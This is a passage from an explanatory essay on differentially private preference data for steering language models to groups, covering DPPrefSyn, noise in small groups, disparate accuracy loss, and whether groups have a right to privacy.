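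Choosing among drafts also works only if one of the drafts is good. In one example from the dataset, someone asks for the phone number of a company's founder, and the preferred reply declines to give it. The reward model selected a draft with an invented number when there were two or four drafts, and a refusal when there were eight or more. If the public model rarely produces the kind of answer a group prefers, that group would need many drafts, and each one adds to the computation for every reply.

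The privacy guarantee here covers one record at a time. If each record is protected at ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the basic group privacy rule gives a user with ten records a weaker guarantee, with ε = 5 and δ of about 0.002. Post-processing preserves a guarantee for any unit, however, so a developer could train the same small reward model with user-wise DP-SGD and protect everything each person contributed. Cho and Sun didn't test this combination, but it looks like the most direct way to protect whole users, since the reward model has few parameters and performed well despite the noise.

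### Private clusters and synthetic pairs

Cho and Sun's method learns one reward for everybody. DPPrefSyn, proposed in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (ICML 2026), also protects full records but learns several rewards and uses them to create a new dataset.

It starts by computing an embedding for each prompt with its preferred answer and another for the same prompt with the rejected answer, and subtracts the second from the first. The result points in the direction of the person's preference. If she chose a plain explanation over a technical one, for example, it points from technical towards plain. The rest of the procedure has four steps:

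1. A private version of principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, shortens each list of differences from 1,024 numbers to 20.
2. A private clustering method sorts the records into five clusters with similar directions.
3. DP-SGD trains a simple reward model for each cluster.
4. For each public prompt, a language model writes five answers. DPPrefSyn picks a cluster at random, favouring larger ones, and that cluster's reward model chooses the best and worst answers as a new preference pair. If their scores are too close, DPPrefSyn discards the pair.

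With a total privacy budget of 4, the first two steps use 0.5 each and the reward models use 3. Each of the five reward models can use the full 3 because each record belongs to only one cluster and can affect only one model. DPPrefSyn drops any cluster with less than a ninth of the records, so it may leave out small groups.

Two details make the guarantee a little weaker than it sounds. The published algorithm appears to use the exact number of records in each cluster when it picks a cluster at random, although strict privacy would require noisy counts. It also sets δ to 1 divided by the number of records, which is loose enough to permit a procedure that publishes one randomly chosen record in full. DPPrefSyn does not do this, but a smaller δ would rule out such a procedure.

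Once the synthetic pairs exist, post-processing lets a developer use them with any training method and any number of models. The developer could delete the original conversations.

The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the answers of a trained model, Pythia 2.8B, to the preferred answers in each test set.

| Dataset | Before training | Real data, ε = 2 | DPPrefSyn, ε = 0.5 | DPPrefSyn, ε = 2 | Real data, no privacy |
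|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 2.1% | 6.2% | 9.9% | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Anthropic-HH | 12.1% | 37.0% | 55.1% | 56.5% | 38.7% |
| Reddit summaries | 11.6% | 62.0% | 67.5% | 68.5% | 64.5% |

Private synthetic data surprisingly beat real data used without privacy protection, largely because a stronger model, Llama 7B chat, wrote the synthetic answers that Pythia learned to imitate. When DPPrefSyn's developers gave the real-data method answers from the same Llama model, its score on OpenAssistant rose from 6.1% to 9.5% at ε = 4, compared with 11.9% for DPPrefSyn. Better answers therefore account for about 60% of the gap.

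Whether training on synthetic pairs beat private training on real data also depended on which model wrote the answers. A 4B Qwen model trained on the synthetic pairs scored 86.5% at ε = 4 when an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3 4B wrote the answers, but only 51.7% when Llama 3 8B wrote them. The same Qwen model scored 54.9% with private training on real data.

These experiments don't show how much the private preferences contributed. Training Pythia on Llama's answers, with the preferred and rejected ones chosen at random or by a public reward model, would help measure this. If Pythia did nearly as well that way, DPPrefSyn would hardly need the private data it protects. The stage that learns from the contrast between preferred and rejected answers added less than two percentage points to the score on Anthropic-HH but between five and ten on the Reddit summaries, so the preferences probably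 mattered more for the summaries.

DPPrefSyn also did well against PREMIA, the membership inference test for preference pairs. On OpenAssistant at ε = 4, the AUROC was about 0.51 for models trained on synthetic pairs and 0.62 to 0.70 for models trained privately on real ones. But the AUROC for synthetic pairs was just as low when DPPrefSyn added no noise, so the protection against this attack came from never showing the model the real text. Someone trying to learn a cluster's preferences would attack the reward models instead, and the paper doesn't test that.

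### When public prompts differ from real ones

Using public prompts saves a lot of privacy budget because DPPrefSyn doesn't have to imitate what users wrote. Its developers argue that the mismatch between public prompts and users' own does little harm, since a person's underlying preferences stay the same whatever she asks about. This is plausible for a preference like plain language, but less convincing for someone who wants short answers about recipes and long ones about her illness.

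In the main OpenAssistant experiment, the public prompts came from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. Replacing them with OpenAssistant's own prompts, which matched the private data, lowered the score from 11.9% to 10.4% at ε = 4, but there were only about 14,000 of these, compared with 52,000 from Alpaca. With 10,000 Alpaca prompts, the score was 9.6%, so the two sources seem about equally good after allowing for the number of prompts.

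Both sets contain everyday requests to an assistant, so this was a mild test. The summarisation experiment was harder, because the preferences came from summaries of Reddit posts and were applied to BBC news articles. The synthetic data still gave better results than the real data. But good summaries of personal stories and news reports probably have a lot in common, such as being short and keeping to the main point.

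Nobody has tested the case that matters most for group steering, where a group's distinctive preferences concern subjects that public prompts rarely mention. For example, a reward model trained on the choices of a clinic's patients might capture how they want a chatbot to discuss their illness. But public prompts about spelling and holiday plans would not reveal that preference, so the synthetic pairs would omit it. Writing prompts about the illness without looking at the private data would use none of the privacy budget, but the developer would have to know which subjects to cover.

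DPPrefSyn also sorts each record separately, so one person's records can end up in different clusters. Its developers tested the clustering on two simulated kinds of annotator, one preferring answers for a primary-school pupil and the other answers for a PhD student. The clusters matched the two kinds with 93% to 96% purity, but the test used no privacy noise and gave each annotator a single, consistent taste, while real users have several. Having a user's records spread across clusters makes it harder to extend the guarantee to whole users. Someone with records in all five clusters affects all five reward models, so DPPrefSyn could no longer save privacy budget by treating the clusters separately.

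## Do the safeguards work for small groups, and for the group as a whole?

Hiding everything one person contributed takes more noise in a small group than in a large one. If one member of a 50-person group changes her mind, the share of the group holding her old view falls by two percentage points. In a group of 5,000, it falls by 0.02 points. The people whom an averaged model serves worst may therefore also lose the most accuracy to privacy protection. Large groups lose little accuracy, but a privacy guarantee for their individual members doesn't hide what the group as a whole thinks.

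### A hundred questions for 50 people or 5,000

Suppose a developer asks a group 100 yes-or-no questions and wants to release the share that answered yes to each. The developer sets a total budget of ε = 1 for everything one member answered and spreads it evenly, so each question gets 0.01. The usual way to release a single number privately is to add a random draw from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero and sharply peaked. Its scale, which is also the average size of the noise, is the most that one person can change the number, divided by the budget. As Qi and colleagues show, one answer among $n$ can shift an average by at most the range of possible answers divided by $n$. A share ranges from 0 to 1, so

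$$\text{noise scale} = \frac{1/n}{0.01} = \frac{1}{0.01\,n}$$

| Group size | Noise scale | Average error from noise | Sampling error for a 50% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 200 points | 7 points |
| 500 | 0.2 | 20 points | 2 points |
| 5,000 | 0.02 | 2 points | 0.7 points |

For the group of 50, the privacy noise could easily turn a true share of 60% into 260% or −140%. Sampling error is also larger for small groups, but it shrinks only with the square root of the group's size, so it is ten times as large for 50 people as for 5,000, while the privacy noise is a hundred times as large.

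Splitting the privacy budget evenly adds more noise than necessary. Tighter accounting, with Gaussian noise and a δ of 0.00001, reduces the standard deviation by about two-thirds, from 2.8 to 1 for the small group and from 0.028 to 0.01 for the large one. The small group's figure is still a hundred times the large group's, because both are proportional to $1/n$.

Releasing less detail doesn't help small groups either. Qi and colleagues tested the exponential mechanism, which releases one randomly chosen answer per question, with more popular answers more likely to be chosen. If a group splits 55 to 45 and the privacy budget is 0.01, their formula gives a 92% chance of picking the real favourite for 5,000 people and a 51% chance for 50. They also tried working out a group's typical answer first and then randomising it. This method treats groups of every size alike, but with four possible answers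 and the same budget, it would release the right one 25.2% of the time, compared with 25% for a blind guess.

### What experiments have found

Training a model differs from releasing a table of averages, so whether small groups lose more is partly an empirical question. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov were the first to show clearly that they can, in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019). They trained a network to read handwritten digits after cutting the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500. Without differential privacy, it recognised 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s, which were still plentiful. With DP-SGD at an ε of about 6, it recognised 77% of 8s and 98% of 2s.

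The drop in accuracy came from clipping and noise acting together. A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, and because the network classified them poorly, their gradients were large. DP-SGD's clipping shrank those gradients the most, and the noise then obscured what was left. With either clipping or noise alone, accuracy on 8s was 93%.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar gaps in judging the sentiment of tweets, where accuracy fell more for African-American English than for standard English. Their test closest to group steering used a next-word predictor trained by federated learning on the posts of 80,000 Reddit users. The private version drifted towards the most common words. Compared with the ordinary version, it worked better for people with very small vocabularies and worse for people who used 500 to 1,000 different words. If private preference training behaves the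 same way, it would lose the preferences that set a group apart while keeping those most people share.

Later work shows that a group's size is only one factor in how much accuracy it loses. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports that accuracy fell 7 points for common classes and 68 for a rare one in one test, but in two others the minority didn't always lose more. In *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025), Demelius, Kowald and colleagues found that private training significantly widened the accuracy gap between two groups on four of six datasets. Tuning the settings specifically for private training removed the extra gap on one of those four and narrowed it on another. However, each trial run uses the private data, so tuning can also leak information.

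In *Not All Minorities Are Equal*, Archbold, Hassan and Cheung (2026) trained image generators on photographs of faces and measured how well a classifier could learn from the generated faces. On one dataset, with a privacy budget of ε = 10, rarer groups clearly lost more performance. At ε = 1 this link disappeared, probably because the classifiers were close to guessing for every group. A second dataset showed no clear link at either budget. Some common groups also did badly, including people in their twenties.

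*How unfair is private learning?* (2022) proves that a model cannot be strictly private, highly accurate on average, and fair all at once. A developer can restore fairness by giving up overall accuracy, but a minority would hardly welcome a model that is fair only because it works badly for everyone.

*Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023), however, describes private models that were nearly as accurate as ordinary ones, with accuracy gaps between groups that were no larger on average. This suggests that the unequal loss of accuracy comes partly from poor private training, which better methods could fix. But if the only information about a group's views comes from its 50 members, the privacy guarantee limits how much any training method can learn about those views.

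Groups that lose accuracy may also get weaker protection. The stated ε is a worst-case limit, and *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) estimates the actual ε for each record. In one test on face photos, the racial group with the lowest accuracy had an average ε 35% higher than the group with the highest. Unusual records have larger gradients, so they affect the model more, even after clipping.

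### Language models and preference training

The evidence from language models is thinner and mostly concerns stereotypes. In *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning*, Srivastava, Mardziel and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model with 82 million parameters and compared the toxicity of its text about men and about women, on a scale from 0 to 1. Text about women was more toxic by 0.016 without differential privacy, 0.052 at ε = 3 and 0.087 at ε = 20. They attribute the wider gap under privacy to noise drowning out rarer, non-stereotypical examples. But the strictest privacy budget adds the most noise, so it should have produced the widest gap, and it produced the narrowest of the private models.

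Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026), in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, got a more favourable result with VaultGemma, a small Google model trained with differential privacy from the start. On one test, where 50% is neutral, VaultGemma preferred the stereotyped sentence in 58% of pairs, compared with 63% for an ordinary model of the same size. This advantage didn't reliably extend to text the models wrote, and on several other tasks all the models were close to guessing. The ordinary models also differed from VaultGemma in ways other than privacy. A model with fewer stereotypes can also still be wrong about what a minority prefers.

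No published study of preference training seems to have measured whether privacy safeguards reduce performance more for small groups. Qi and colleagues pool their scores across regions. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* reports overall win rates, and Jiang and colleagues train towards a single standard for everyone.

How well the safeguards work for small groups probably depends on the method. Flipping labels at random multiplies every group's error by the same factor, about 2.2 at ε = 1. For a single question, an error of 7 points in a group of 50 becomes 15, and an error of 0.7 points in a group of 5,000 becomes 1.5. The small group's error remains ten times the large group's, instead of growing to a hundred times. The private reward model of Cho and Sun clips almost nothing, so it should avoid the clipping half of the mechanism that Bagdasaryan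 and Shmatikov identified. It would probably treat minorities better than ordinary DP-SGD does, but Cho and Sun leave separate rewards for different groups to future work.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to merge small groups into larger ones. Suppose 20% of a 50-person group favours something, and a developer merges the group with 4,950 people, 60% of whom favour it. The merged share is 59.6%, with noise of only about two points, but it differs from the small group's share by almost 40 points. Wu and Bodhwani warn about this kind of hidden error. Merging makes sense only if the groups differ by less than the noise it removes, and a developer who hasn't measured the small group can't easily check that.

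Asking fewer questions reduces the noise in each answer. If the developer uses the whole privacy budget on one question, the group of 50 gets a noise scale of 0.02, the same as the group of 5,000 gets on each of its hundred questions. The developer could then fill in the other answers with a predictor trained on other groups, as Srewa and colleagues do. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found that learning traits shared between groups helps when the worst-served group is a minority. Their method raised win rates by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF, but without any privacy protection.

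Borrowing from other groups can obscure a small group's own views. Suppose the group of 50 answers 20 questions at ε = 0.05 each, which gives a noise scale of 0.4, and that a prediction based only on other groups is typically off by, say, ten percentage points. If the two sources are combined to minimise the expected error, the group's own answers get about 3% of the weight. For a group of 5,000 they would get 99%. The small group's estimate would look reasonable but mostly describe other people, and it would be least accurate on the questions where the group differs most from them.

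Collecting more data works only if there are more people to ask, and a clinic with 50 patients can't recruit 5,000. Asking each patient for more answers would split the same privacy budget further. The developer could instead give the small group a larger budget, but matching the large group's accuracy on all hundred questions would take a total ε of 100, which is too high to protect anyone.

Some developers set a minimum group size. DPPrefSyn, for example, discards small clusters because the smallest one determines the privacy loss from training. *Label differential privacy via clustering* (2021) proves that, in a simple learning task, no method can both protect labels and learn them usefully once clusters are small compared with the number of possible labels. A sensible minimum therefore depends on how many different answers people can give.

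A minimum group size without noise offers weak protection, though. If a developer reports that 30 of 51 members agree, and later that 29 of the remaining 50 do, anyone who knows who left can work out that this person agreed. The minimum also leaves groups below it with the averaged model that steering was supposed to improve on.

Changing the training can sometimes help. Srivastava and colleagues reduced the extra bias by adding a copy of each sentence with the gender swapped, but each person's text then appears twice, and the privacy accounting has to allow for that. *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation* (2022) tested training that concentrates on the worst-served group, much like the fair aggregation rules for federated learning. With that method, strict privacy narrowed the gaps between groups on four of five datasets, whereas with ordinary training it widened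 them. The improvements were large for face recognition but small for text.

### A private model still reveals the group

If 4,750 of a group's 5,000 members hold some religious belief, a survey of the group will show a share of about 95% whether or not any particular member answers. Anyone who sees that result and knows that a woman belongs to the group can be about 95% sure that she holds the belief, even if she refused to answer. This does not violate differential privacy, because the guess did not use her data.

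Qi and colleagues trained a model on how people in different countries answer opinion questions, and measured how far its answers were from the real distributions. The distance was 0.372 before training, 0.182 after ordinary training and 0.189 after training on answers randomised for privacy at ε = 5. The private model was almost as informative about each country as the ordinary one, which is the intended result for a steered model. In another experiment, they trained a model on regions' average answers without privacy protection, and found that an attacker could often tell which region a record came from. They don't report repeating the attack on their private models.

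Accurate group predictions are useful to people other than the developer. A drug company with a predictor for a clinic's patients could test hundreds of adverts on it and send the patients whichever scored best. Because of the post-processing rule, these tests would use none of the privacy budget. The company could easily discard adverts that patients would dislike, though a high predicted rating doesn't prove that an advert will persuade anyone.

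Profiling does a different kind of harm. An employer who wants to avoid union supporters might reject everyone from a group in which 70% support unions. This would harm the 70% by exposing their view, and the other 30% by wrongly treating them as union supporters. Better individual privacy wouldn't help any of them.

The privacy noise makes a group of 50 hard to serve, but also hard to profile. Large groups get accurate answers, but the noise conceals almost nothing about them as a group.

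### Can a group have a right to privacy?

Some philosophers think that protecting each member separately doesn't fully protect the group. In *Group Privacy: A Defence and an Interpretation* (2017), which Qi and colleagues cite, Luciano Floridi argues that a group can hold rights as a whole, and that sometimes the group, rather than any of its members, is the proper holder of a right to privacy. One objection is that groups are artificial, since an analyst can divide people up in endless ways. Floridi accepts that analysts design groups, but replies that the purpose behind the division can then be judged. His reply fits steered models well, because a developer who sorts users into clusters creates groups that didn't exist before.

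Statisticians reply that useful findings require this kind of inference, from the people in a dataset to others like them. If a trial shows that a medicine works less well in women, we learn something about women who were never in the trial, and keeping the result secret would hurt them. Demelius and colleagues describe the aim of differential privacy as learning patterns from data while protecting information about individuals. A method that also hid the patterns could not be used to steer a model to a group's preferences.

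I think the reply defeats the claim that groups have a general right to keep facts about themselves secret. It would also be unclear who could exercise such a right, since members disagree, and a group's leaders might use it to block research that embarrasses them. But the reply doesn't show that every use of a group prediction is acceptable. The clinic's patients could reasonably want a chatbot to predict how they like to discuss their illness and still object to an advertiser using the same predictor. No value of ε distinguishes between those two uses, so the developer has to control who can query the model and for what purpose.

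A patients' association could negotiate such terms for its members, but people in an unnamed cluster have no association to represent them and usually don't know they belong to a group.
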